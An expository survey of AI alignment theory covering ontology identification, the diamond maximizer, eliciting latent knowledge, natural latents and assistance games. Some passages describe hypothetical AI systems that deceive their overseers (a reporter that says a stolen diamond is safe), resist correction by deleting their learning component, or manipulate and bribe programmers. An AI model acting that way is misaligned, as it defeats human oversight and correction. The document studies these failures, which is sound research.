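The model may not even represent AIXI's surroundings directly. Arbital describes a program that simulates another universe, where a superintelligent civilization evolves and has a motive to predict the webcam's next bit. To count the diamonds in AIXI's surroundings, a utility function would have to decode that universe, find the civilization, decode its thoughts, locate a concept that resembles "diamond", and rely on the civilization having already worked out how many there were.

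Arbital calls the general difficulty the ontology identification problem. An ontology is the stock of things that a model treats as existing, such as atoms, fields or people. The problem is to connect a goal to an agent's model of the world when nobody knows in advance what that model will look like. It has two parts:

- **Unknown representation.** The designer knows what diamond is but cannot find it in the agent's model, as with AIXI's programs.
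- **Unknown substrate.** The designer doesn't know what diamond ultimately consists of. Carbon nuclei contain protons and protons contain quarks, but there may be something beneath quarks that nobody has discovered.

The problem is older than the diamond example. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that starts with an ontology its programmers understand and later replaces it. The agent cannot apply its old utility function to the new ontology without some translation. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that a designer's description of an object might match nothing in the model an agent learns.

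### AIXI-atomic

Arbital isolates the second part of the problem with a thought experiment in which programmers around 1900 know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. They build AIXI-atomic, a variant of the finite AIXI-tl. Each of its hypotheses is a simulated universe of classical atoms rather than an arbitrary program. All the hypotheses use the same format, which gives every atom a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. It can read any hypothesis, so unknown representation is no longer a difficulty.

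Classical physics fails even for familiar things (it implies that a hot object gives off unlimited energy as ultraviolet light), so the thought experiment allows the programmers to add special rules that reproduce everything they have observed so far. It also allows them to give the agent a function that converts the light reaching the webcam in a simulated universe into webcam data. AIXI-atomic runs on the only hypercomputer in the real universe, which nothing can damage.

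The agent then updates its probabilities and plans ahead as AIXI does, but it maximizes the number of atoms in diamond instead of reward. A faked picture of a diamond does not count toward this goal, because a hypothesis that includes the fake also includes the actual atoms producing the picture, which are not diamond.

The trouble starts with an experiment the programmers did not foresee, such as the scattering experiments that led Ernest Rutherford to the atomic nucleus in 1911.

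1. The results contradict every hypothesis in which the laboratory consists of classical atoms arranged as they appear to be. The agent eliminates those hypotheses.
2. It cannot move to a hypothesis with nuclei in it, because it has none. Whatever explains the results must be an arrangement of classical atoms.
3. Some arrangements produce each strange result by a separate coincidence. Every new result makes such an arrangement longer to describe, and so less probable.
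4. Another arrangement contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the output to the webcam. It takes many bits to describe, but the description doesn't grow with each new result. Arbital expects this to become the simplest atomic hypothesis that fits the evidence.
5. The utility function counts diamond in the universe that contains the enormous computer. A diamond in the laboratory is now only a pattern in that computer's memory, and it scores nothing.

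AIXI-atomic therefore chooses its actions for their effects on an imaginary universe outside the simulation. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do. There is no reason to expect it to make real diamonds.

It may seem that the fault lies in the narrow range of hypotheses, and that the agent would behave better if it could also consider quantum universes. It would not, as long as the utility function finds no type-6 atoms in them and returns 0. Suppose the evidence leaves a probability of one in a million on atomic universes and puts the rest on quantum ones. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

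EU(*a*) = 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × U_atomic(*a*).

The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects which action is best. The agent would rank actions the same way whether the probability of an atomic universe were one in a trillion or 1. An agent that cannot believe in quantum universes therefore behaves the same way as one that believes in them but cannot find anything to value there. In Arbital's metaphor, AIXI-atomic cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, which our universe does not contain.

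Programmers today would avoid this mistake but might make a similar one. People have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and physicists still have no accepted theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity. A designer who wrote the current theory into the agent would be assuming that it describes the most basic level of reality. Arbital recommends a design that doesn't depend on this assumption or, failing that, one whose designers state it plainly.

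### Rebinding the goal

People handle such discoveries easily. When physicists found the nucleus, people still wanted diamonds and concluded that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and that a bond had always been a pair of shared electrons. Arbital calls the task of making an agent do the same the utility rebinding problem. When a new model replaces an old one, the agent needs a rule for turning its old utility function into one that fits the new model and preserves the original intent. Arbital reported no known formula that gives the commonsense answer. "The utility of whatever carbon turns out to be" is a residual term of the kind that *Unbounded analysis* warns about.

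The human example shows that a mind can rebind its goals, but not that it always succeeds. Arbital compares AIXI-atomic to someone who learns that reality consists of atoms and the void and concludes that nothing in it can matter. On this account, human desires attach to the brain's ready-made representations of people and places. A description in terms of atoms doesn't trigger those desires, so the person fails to find the things they value in it and wrongly concludes that they don't exist.

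A realistic machine would face the problem much sooner. It could not model everything atom by atom, so it would keep looking for more efficient representations. One of these might drop the type number 6, which marks carbon, without any change in physics, and a hand-written utility function that relied on that number could no longer identify carbon. An agent on a vast computer doesn't need more efficient representations, so new physics is the clearer example for it.

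### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

An agent that discovers neutrons also discovers that there is more than one kind of carbon. Carbon-12 has six neutrons and carbon-14 has eight, and the two form the same chemical bonds. The old goal could be translated to count every nucleus with six protons, or only those that also have six neutrons. The old model had a single category, carbon, so the old goal contains no information about which translation is right. A rule for rebinding can always choose one, but it has to base the choice on something other than the old goal. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond settles the question with the words "any number of neutrons", which he could include only because he already knew about neutrons.

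Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning whether we should care about it as we care about people. We might know for certain that a chimpanzee has a smaller frontal cortex than a human, some capacity for planning and empathy, and no recursive language. Someone who values "persons" must still decide whether that combination counts as one. Translating "person" into a description of brains settles the question, even if the translator doesn't notice.

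So part of the problem is a value judgment. A formula may give an answer, but the answer will match what people want only if the formula contains information about what they want. A discussion under *Implications of automated ontology identification* applies this point to a hoped-for method that would learn concepts from a limited set of human answers to objective questions. To get value-laden cases right as well, the method would need a source of information about our values. One participant replied that the information came from the assumption that a true boundary exists, but assuming that a boundary exists does not determine where it is.

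Commenters on Soares's post discuss an agent that sets out to make water, learns that there are two kinds, ordinary and heavy, and is left to decide for itself what to do. It might waste its effort turning each into the other, settle on heavy water alone, or make 90% heavy and 10% ordinary, depending on the details of how it reflects on its goals. The last two could be stable outcomes of reflection, but a capable agent would tend to abandon the first because it undoes its own work.

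Whether carbon-14 counts as diamond material hardly affects the maximizer's best plan. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of any sample decays within about 5,700 years. It is also heavier, so an agent that made its own carbon would get fewer atoms from the same amount of matter. A maximizer would therefore fill the universe with carbon-12 diamond either way. The ruling on what counts as a person could change the whole outcome. If a mind slightly simpler than a chimpanzee's counted as a full person, an agent that maximized the number of persons might fill the universe with such minds, because they would take the fewest resources to make. A rule that identified the typical cases would mostly be enough for diamond, but with human values, strong search may push the outcome toward exactly the cases on which people have no settled view.

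Arbital suggests separating the two parts. One question is how an agent should rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only isotope. Another is how it could at least make sure to include carbon-12 and recognize doubtful cases so that it can ask someone. The first question involves no value judgment, and it was still open.

### Is diamond really easier than human values?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's article, called diamond a good example to have at hand but doubted that it was much easier than what people really care about. A longer comment under Arbital's article on ontology identification explains a similar doubt. Because diamond looks so simple, people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. The commenter argued that this approach is hopeless for human values and almost as hopeless for diamond. In the serious proposals,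 the commenter continued, a machine learns from its perceptions what words refer to. The process by which it learned the meaning of "programmer" would keep working after a change in physics, so there would be no separate rebinding step. According to the commenter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised the same objection.

The objection is a strong one against using AIXI-atomic as evidence. That agent fails because somebody wrote a false theory of physics into it, and other designs may avoid the mistake. But learning the meaning of a word from perceptions brings back the ambiguity that Cohen and colleagues found in learning from reward, because every image that fits "diamond" also fits "whatever makes the webcam show a diamond". The commenter conceded that getting agents to care about things in the real world seems to be a real problem, but thought diamonds were a strange way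 to approach it.

Christiano's doubt also weakens a common inference, made on Arbital, that if we cannot specify an agent that maximizes diamond, we probably cannot specify one that pursues much more complicated values. This holds for designs that specify the goal directly. It is less clear for designs that defer to people, because an agent that reliably did what people meant could make diamonds on request. For those designs, diamond may be no easier than human values, so the failure to solve the diamond problem first is not further evidence that alignment is hard.

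Alex Turner thinks the diamond maximizer is the wrong problem to study. His *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) uses diamonds, as Yudkowsky does, to set human values aside, but it aims to train an AI that makes a great many diamonds without trying to maximize them. In the comments on *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a reply to his proposal, he argues that an agent devoted to one simple quantity is "anti-natural" and extremely hard to get. He adds that assuming unlimited computing power leads researchers to think of designs that search exhaustively for the best plan, which he considers basically impossible to align. Soares answers that a training method that makes an AI care somewhat about diamonds addresses a different question. He expects the first powerful minds to be tangled, with no distinct place for a goal, and he values the diamond problem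 because it directs attention to building a mind that has one.

Turner may be right about which machines people will build, and if so, the diamond maximizer is a poor guide to them. It is still relevant to what anyone could specify for an unlimited computer, which could do all the search required but would still need a definition of "diamond" that nobody has supplied. The case that this problem is deep rests on the fact that nobody has solved it, since nobody has proved that a solution is impossible. The argument from AIXI covers only hypotheses that a designer cannot read, so it would not apply to a richer language for hypotheses in which "diamond" had a recognizable form under any physics.

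## Attempts to attach a goal to a learned model of the world

An agent that learns its own model of the world needs some rule for finding what its designers care about, such as diamonds, in that model. Researchers have proposed several such rules since 2011, though one of those researchers has argued that a trained agent might not need one.

### Translating the goal from an old model to a new one

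Suppose programmers have assigned a utility to each state of an agent's old model, O₀. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc looks for a function φ that maps each state of the new model, O₁, to a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

Both models must be finite lists of hidden states. For each action, a matrix T gives the chances of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the chances of each observation in each state. A good map lets either model stand in for the other. We should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the answer back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. De Blanc therefore adds a map ψ in the other direction and chooses the pair that minimizes

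D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

adding up the T terms over all actions. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

De Blanc's example is a robot that starts with a model of its corridor as four cells long. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The second column below shows the map that de Blanc's program found. The third column shows his translated goal, and the last applies his map to a different goal, standing in the third cell of the original four.

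| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility, if the goal was the right end | Utility, if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The robot still goes to the right end, as desired. The result in the last column is more doubtful. The third of four cells was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, these descriptions refer to different cells, and the map uses the second without any evidence that the programmers meant it. This choice resembles the one about carbon-14.

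The map also depends only on how states behave. For example, a vault that nobody can see into might have a lever that fills it with diamonds if it is empty and empties it if it is full. The two states look the same from outside, and the lever switches each to the other, so a map that swaps "full" and "empty" scores exactly as well as one that doesn't. An agent that wanted diamonds and used the swapped map would pull the lever on a full vault and empty it.

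De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it is impractical for large models, though a vast finite computer would remove that obstacle. Its advantage is that nobody has to understand the new model. Any program with bounded memory has a finite number of states, so the method could in principle be applied to the opaque hypotheses of AIXI-tl. But the formula gives every state equal weight, so the best overall match between two theories of physics may get carbon wrong if that makes everything else match slightly better.

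### Computing utility from the model's internal states

Bill Hibbard's proposal in *Model-based Utility Functions* starts with no old model at all. The agent first learns a model q from its history h of actions and observations. It then computes

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u₀(h, z),

where z runs over the possible histories of q's internal states. If one of those states records what is behind a closed door, the utility function can depend on it, which AIXI's reward cannot.

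The model q is the single most probable program given the history. Hibbard proves in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that a finite search will find it if the candidates are programs with limited memory and access to random numbers. A program that merely lists every observation so far explains the history perfectly. If that program is n bits long, no longer program can be more probable, because Hibbard gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 4^(−ℓ). Only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter, so the search needs a vast but finite computer rather than a hypercomputer.

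He tests the idea on a small world that includes a delusion box. The world has three on/off variables that update one another in a fixed pattern, except that one of them takes the wrong value 1% of the time. The agent observes two of the variables and scores a point whenever its action matches the third, which it has to infer. It can also use the delusion box to overwrite both observations. This would not raise its score, which depends on the hidden variable. The agent would also lose track of the random errors, and the accuracy of its guesses would fall toward chance. It therefore leaves its observations alone.

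The randomness matters because in a deterministic world the agent could learn the pattern once and predict the hidden variable forever, so it would have no reason to keep looking (though no reason to deceive itself either). *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows, in reply to Hibbard, that a utility function over states does not always prevent self-delusion. The state of the world includes the agent's sensors, so the reward that a sensor displays is also a function of the state, and an agent that maximizes this function will fix the display at 1. To prevent this, the designer has to select the right part of the state for the utility function to depend on.

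Hibbard's agent selects the variable its goal depends on with a description, "the environment variable that is not observed", which fits exactly one variable in the toy world. In another world it might fit several variables or none. For real agents he imagines descriptions made of text, pictures and measurements, so that a goal could be "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". He assumes that the agent will have an algorithm for matching such descriptions to its model. Hibbard later added that the agent should recompute both its model and its utility function as it learns more. It would then repeat the match after every discovery, which AIXI-atomic did not do. But solving the diamond problem requires finding such a matching algorithm, so the proposal leaves that part unsolved for goals like John Smith's health.

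### Hypotheses written in a language that designers can search

The matching would be easier if designers controlled the form of the model. Arbital suggests a "transparent" prior, which admits only hypotheses written in a language of objects and causes and so excludes explanations with no identifiable parts. One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, a list of variables with rules for how their present values affect their next ones. These networks can imitate any computer with bounded memory, so the restriction reduces predictive power only slightly.

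A designer could then search each hypothesis for a pattern. For diamond, the pattern might be an object made of six smaller objects of each of three kinds (protons, neutrons and electrons), joined to four similar objects in a tetrahedron. The search would not depend on what the agent called these objects, and it could run again whenever the model changed. This pattern requires six neutrons, so it excludes carbon-14. The designer could instead search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, but that search might find a screen instead of a stone. It might also find distant superintelligences. Arbital credits Christiano with the observation that they could simulate many copies of the agent, and so make themselves the most probable cause of everything it sees.

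The main objection is that a network that can imitate any computer can imitate one running an opaque program. Suppose the network needs 1,000 bits to describe a general-purpose computer, and some opaque program predicts the agent's observations in 4,000 bits. The network can then make the same predictions in about 5,000 bits. If the shortest direct description of atoms and their bonds takes 6,000 bits, the prior favors the opaque program by a factor of 2^1000, and the search for carbon finds only parts of the imitated computer. The approach works if the direct description is shorter than the opaque program and the imitated computer combined. That may be true of our universe, but nobody has shown it for any particular language.

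A transparent language would also need to describe the world at several levels, so that "wing", "atom" and "quark" could all describe parts of the same airplane. Arbital reported that nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such multi-level descriptions, even given unlimited computing power.

### Goals about which computations the universe runs

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI theorist, and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021. Each hypothesis describes physical states in its own terms, but it must also describe how those states relate to the outputs of a list of computer programs, which is the same for every hypothesis. The utility function depends only on what the programs output and which of them the universe runs, so the function stays well defined when the theory of physics changes.

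A universe runs a program if something in the universe would have been different had the program's output been different. Suppose a program R outputs 0 or 1, and an agent doesn't know which. A hypothetical universe where a lamp is on if R outputs 1 and off if it outputs 0 runs R. If the lamp would be on either way, the universe doesn't run R. Kosoy and Appel's "bridge transform" is a mathematical operation that extends this test to every program at once.

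The test fails if the agent already knows the output. Every universe is consistent with 2 + 2 being 4, so every universe would count as running that sum. Kosoy and Appel found that ordinary probabilities have much the same problem, since nearly all programs then count as running all the time. They therefore represent uncertainty by a set of probability distributions and judge each plan by the distribution under which it does worst. Averaging over the set instead would lead back to ordinary Bayesian reasoning, as Kosoy explains in the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

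A designer who wants diamonds would choose a theory in which diamond has an exact definition, such as nonrelativistic quantum mechanics. A history full of diamonds then counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates that history. Deeper physics wouldn't matter as long as it still ran the same computation. Kosoy and Appel left open how to handle a theory that involves chance.

They also considered a translation like de Blanc's, which would map each hypothesis's physical states to the terms of the goal. They rejected it because the map would become part of the hypothesis. An absurd law that refers to the map, such as one that doubles a constant of physics when every paperclip is red, would then take few extra bits to state.

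The theory does not distinguish a computation that nature runs from one that somebody runs on a machine, which is a problem if the goal is to make diamonds. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the underlying view is that a thing exists if the universe instantiates the right computation anywhere and in any way. An agent with a powerful computer could apparently satisfy its goal by simulating a universe packed with diamond, which is much easier than making one. Anyone who wanted physical diamonds would have specified the wrong goal. Counting simulated things as real is less clearly a mistake for human values, because many people think a simulated person would matter.

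#### The monotonicity problem

In the original theory, running more computations can never make the world worse. Suppose an agent cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. It may prefer either color, but it must rank a universe with both experiences at least as high as a universe with only one, and a universe with neither lowest, so it cannot prefer not existing to being in the red room.

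This restriction, called monotonicity, arises because the agent plans for the worst case, and no hypothesis can rule out that the universe runs further computations in finer detail than the hypothesis describes. A computation the agent wants to prevent therefore counts against every plan, including plans that would prevent it, so the agent's aversion to it doesn't affect its choice.

The consequences are odd. The destruction of everything is always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world of misery is never bad on balance. People can easily imagine futures worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offered several responses:

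- A perfect physicalist would obey the rule, and humans are not perfect physicalists.
- Something in the theory is wrong or missing.
- Nobody can be certain that death is the end, so an agent may prefer death to the worst outcome because it gives some weight to an afterlife.
- We should accept the strange conclusion.

They also argued that the practical damage would be small. An AI that adopted a user's values in this distorted form would choose wrongly between destruction and something worse, but they wrote that something must already have gone badly wrong for it to face that choice. This reply underrates the importance of choices made under risk. Such an AI would accept any chance of a future worse than extinction in exchange for an equal reduction in the chance of extinction, and it could face that trade long before either disaster was near. In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*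 called monotonicity the biggest limitation of the earlier version and presented new definitions intended to remove it.

Kosoy's alignment proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), depends on this theory. The AI looks for agents among the computations the universe runs. It picks out its precursors, the agents whose choices determined whether the AI would run. It then identifies the human user among the precursors, infers the user's utility function and acts on it. Because the AI would recognize its user as a computation with a certain causal role, a designer would not need to describe a human body in terms of atoms or fields. Kosoy has called PreDCA the most promising direction she knows for solving alignment. The proposal assumes that a person is a program with a fairly definite utility function, and that the classification step can separate the user from everything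 else that influenced the AI's creation.

### Eliciting what a trained network represents

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the same puzzle for neural networks and called it "eliciting latent knowledge". Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with cameras and many mechanical devices. One network, the predictor, learns to forecast what the cameras will show after any sequence of operations. To forecast well, it has to represent a lot about what happens in the vault, including things the cameras miss.

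The owners want to know whether the diamond will still be there. They train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions in English. The training examples are cases in which people can tell the right answer. Two very different reporters would get all of them right:

- The direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond inside the predictor and reports it.
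- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and reports that.

If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera showing the diamond in place, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. The owners cannot label such cases correctly for the training set, because the screen would fool them.

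Christiano, Cotra and Xu studied the problem as a game in which one player proposes a training method and another looks for a possible situation in which it fails. One proposal is to choose the simplest reporter that answers every training question correctly. This proposal has a counterexample, although the direct translator might seem simpler than the human simulator because it only has to look something up rather than imitate a human mind.

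1. Let the predictor represent the vault in terms of some physics that no person has thought of. Nothing in it corresponds neatly to "diamond".
2. The direct translator must now contain a long set of rules that connect this physics to ordinary objects. Say the rules take two billion parameters.
3. The human simulator only needs the predicted video and a model of how people interpret videos. Its size doesn't depend on how alien the predictor is. Say it takes one billion parameters, or fewer if the predictor already contains a model of people that it can reuse.
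4. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the method selects the smaller one, the human simulator.
5. The thief arrives with the screen, and the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

A commenter under *Implications of automated ontology identification* also argues that a strong demand for simplicity may exclude the direct translator, which has to translate from a large and sophisticated predictor. More computing power can make this worse, since a stronger predictor can depart further from human concepts.

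Other proposals have similar problems. One is to penalize reporters that work with many different predictors, since a human simulator uses only a predictor's video. But a human simulator could include an unnecessary check that makes it fail on every predictor except one. Another proposal is to require a reporter's answers to be consistent with each other. But a reporter could imitate people on the questions they can judge and invent a consistent story about everything else.

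Another comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* gives the general form of these counterexamples. Two possible worlds can agree on every labeled case but have different right answers in some new case, so no method that learns only from the labels can be right in both. A method that must never wrongly answer "yes, the diamond is safe" has to answer "no" in the new case, even in the world where the diamond is safe. The argument doesn't rule out a method that uses more than labels, such as an assumption about how the predictor represents things. The counterexamples also don't show that real training usually produces human simulators. But Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that works in the worst case, which is a demanding standard but a reasonable one for an answer in principle.

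### Concepts that different learners share

The most hopeful assumption about the predictor is that it uses roughly the same concepts as we do. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this must happen. Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and their models make the same predictions about both. Each model explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable, or latent. Alice's latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

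- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, learning X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** Either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine Λ.

Temperature is their standard example. The molecules in two separate parts of a gas are related only through the temperature both parts share (mediation), and measuring either part reveals that temperature (redundancy).

If Alice's latent Λ is natural, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of any latent of Bob's that meets the mediation condition. All the information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's latent. Redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ share Λ, so Bob's latent must contain Λ. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since both satisfy mediation trivially. A latent that is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's must therefore be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is what redundancy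 requires.

The result still holds approximately when its conditions are met with small errors, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, flipped in two batches of 1,000. One can nearly always tell from either batch which side came up more often in the other, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

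In the SmartVault case, the theorem would show that a direct translator exists if "the diamond is in the vault" is a natural latent. It would not show that the translator is simple or that training would find it, and the counterexample above depends on the possibility that a translator exists but training does not find it because it is too complex. An unlimited computer could search for the translator, but the search would require specifying which natural latent to find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents over which parts of the world.

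The choice of X₁ and X₂ is a more serious obstacle for a diamond maximizer. If they are two stretches of video, redundancy makes every natural latent a function of the video, so the latent cannot distinguish a diamond from a perfect fake any better than a score for AIXI's webcam images could. For the latent to refer to the diamond itself, X₁ and X₂ would have to be parts of the world, such as the diamond's two halves. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on those parts, but finding them inside an unfamiliar model is much of the original problem.

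Wentworth and Lorell cite several kinds of evidence that learners often share concepts in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings beforehand. Researchers find structures inside neural networks that appear to represent human concepts. Engineers can merge parts of separately trained networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. This is good evidence about systems of roughly human ability that learn from human data, but weaker evidence about an unlimited predictor. Wentworth and Lorell explain the convergence partly by limited bandwidth, which tends to make learners keep only the information that connects one part of the world to another. An unlimited predictor would not have this limit and could track every particle.

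Physics also gives some reason for caution, because even the textbook derivation of temperature from molecular motion depends on a choice of how coarsely to describe the gas, and different observers could choose differently. Observers share a natural latent only if they have divided up the world in the same way.

### Training an agent to want diamonds without a formula

Alex Turner's 2022 proposal aims to train an agent to want diamonds without defining them. A network first learns about the world by predicting large amounts of data and imitating people, and so acquires some internal concept of diamonds. Its trainers then reward it for reaching real diamonds in a variety of settings. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, and at this stage the most consistent of these is one that recognizes a diamond and steers the agent toward it. Turner expects this to grow into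 a lasting motive. By the time the agent is clever enough to think about its reward register or its own training, it would already want diamonds, and it would protect that desire because it could foresee that losing it would lead to fewer diamonds. If its understanding of physics changed, the agent itself would have a reason to work out what counts as a diamond in the new theory.

Learning from reward is ambiguous here too, because every reward for reaching a diamond also fits the concept of something that looks like one. Turner relies on the learner to favor the ordinary concept of a diamond because it is already available and useful. In his reply, Soares doubts that a desire formed this way would still be for diamonds once the AI began to examine and reorganize its own motives. He thinks training would probably produce a mixture of drives that all led the AI to diamonds at the time, but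 that a superintelligence could satisfy many of them better with something else. Turner answers that the agent needs only one strong motive that is really about diamonds.

Turner's argument depends on the learner's limits, because the desire for diamonds has to form before the agent considers seizing its reward. AIXI considers every hypothesis from its first step. A designer with a vast computer could still build those limits in and run Turner's procedure a trillion times with different settings. To choose among the trained agents, the designer would again need a trustworthy reporter, this time to distinguish the agents that wanted diamonds from those that wanted something that had only looked like diamonds in training.

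## Assistance games, in which a machine must learn what a person wants

A method for finding diamonds in a model of the world only helps designers who can say what they are looking for, and nobody can write down human values. Programmers could not write rules for recognizing a cat in a video either, so they trained a program to do it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers the same indirect approach to values, in which designers specify how the machine will learn its goal and people provide the evidence it learns from.

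### Value learners

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that resembles AIXI but has a set of possible utility functions in place of a reward. The agent doesn't know which function is correct, so it averages over them. In the notation of Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w | e, *a*) × [ Σ_U U(w) × P(U | w) ],

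where w runs over possible worlds, e is the evidence so far, and P(U | w) is the probability that U is the correct utility function if the agent is in world w.

The formula doesn't provide P(U | w), the link from facts to values. Dewey's agent can learn any utility function, but only if its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function. The agent cannot discover from experience that the link is wrong, because it uses the link to interpret its experience. In the comments on *Superintelligence 21*, a summary of Nick Bostrom's discussion of value learning, one reader doubted that anyone could fully specify how to evaluate the evidence, and asked why we should expect the set of candidate utility functions to contain an adequate one.

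The same summary explains what a good link would achieve. Suppose an owner says "friendly" whenever he approves of something. An agent that pursues reward would try to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as evidence of something else, and would gain nothing by tricking the owner into saying it, because the trick would make the evidence unreliable. Another commenter objected that torturing the owner until he says "friendly" also fits the training examples. That depends on the link. Torture works if the link treats saying the word as what makes an action good, but it is pointless if the link treats the word as a report of a fact that already holds.

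Armstrong's example of a bad link is an agent that can either bake one cake or kill three people. It gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths, and it can ask its programmer which is correct. If it doesn't ask, it kills three people, because that has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while baking a cake has only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it asks, it will do whichever the programmer says is right, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it should therefore ask.

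A small mistake in the formula reverses this result. If the agent judges its future actions by its present, evenly divided values, asking is worth only 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 1, and the agent prefers not to know. Soares describes a learner with a similar fault. It gives a high rating to a world full of mechanical figures that mimic happiness, foresees that further training would lower this rating, and removes the part of itself that learns.

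Another fault appears if the programmer's answer makes a utility function correct instead of reporting that it is. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided between making cakes and killing people, and killing three people has an expected utility of 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask, and kills them. If cakes were the easier option, it would scheme to get the answer "cake". Armstrong suggests that such an agent might ask leading questions, wait until people are tired, or bribe them.

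His remedy requires that no action can change the expected probability of any utility function, whatever other fact we take as given. Without that last condition, the agent could still have a reason to avoid information. If it learns that "the right option is the harder one", for example, cake and death may remain equally probable overall, but the agent now expects to achieve less and would rather not have been told. The agent meets the full requirement if the correct utility function is a fixed fact that it can learn about but cannot influence.

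### The game and its rules

The assistance game makes the person's values a fixed fact of this kind. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a person H and a robot R, with these parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a rule T that gives the chances of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
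- a set Θ of possible values for a parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and θ;
- a distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a randomly chosen state and value of θ, and only the person sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, act, and receive the same reward. The robot tries to satisfy the person's desires without adopting them as its own. If it learns that the person wants coffee, its goal is for the person to have coffee, not to have some itself.

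When a person and a robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand and the true value is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples.

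A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot would conclude that θ was below 0.5, use the average, 0.25, as its estimate, and make 90 staples, which are actually worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that her preference is nearly even, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own choice and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

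In the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. If she makes two staples, the robot can therefore infer that θ is below about 0.446. If she had ignored the robot when choosing, it could infer only that θ is below 0.5. What the robot should learn from an action thus depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

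### What an exact solution requires

Solving the game mathematically means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to a problem with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule for choosing an action based on θ. The coordinator's problem has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a state and a value of θ. If all the sets are finite and γ is below 1, a large enough finite computer can find a pair of policies whose expected total reward is arbitrarily close to the maximum, by searching so far ahead that later rewards would add almost nothing to the total.

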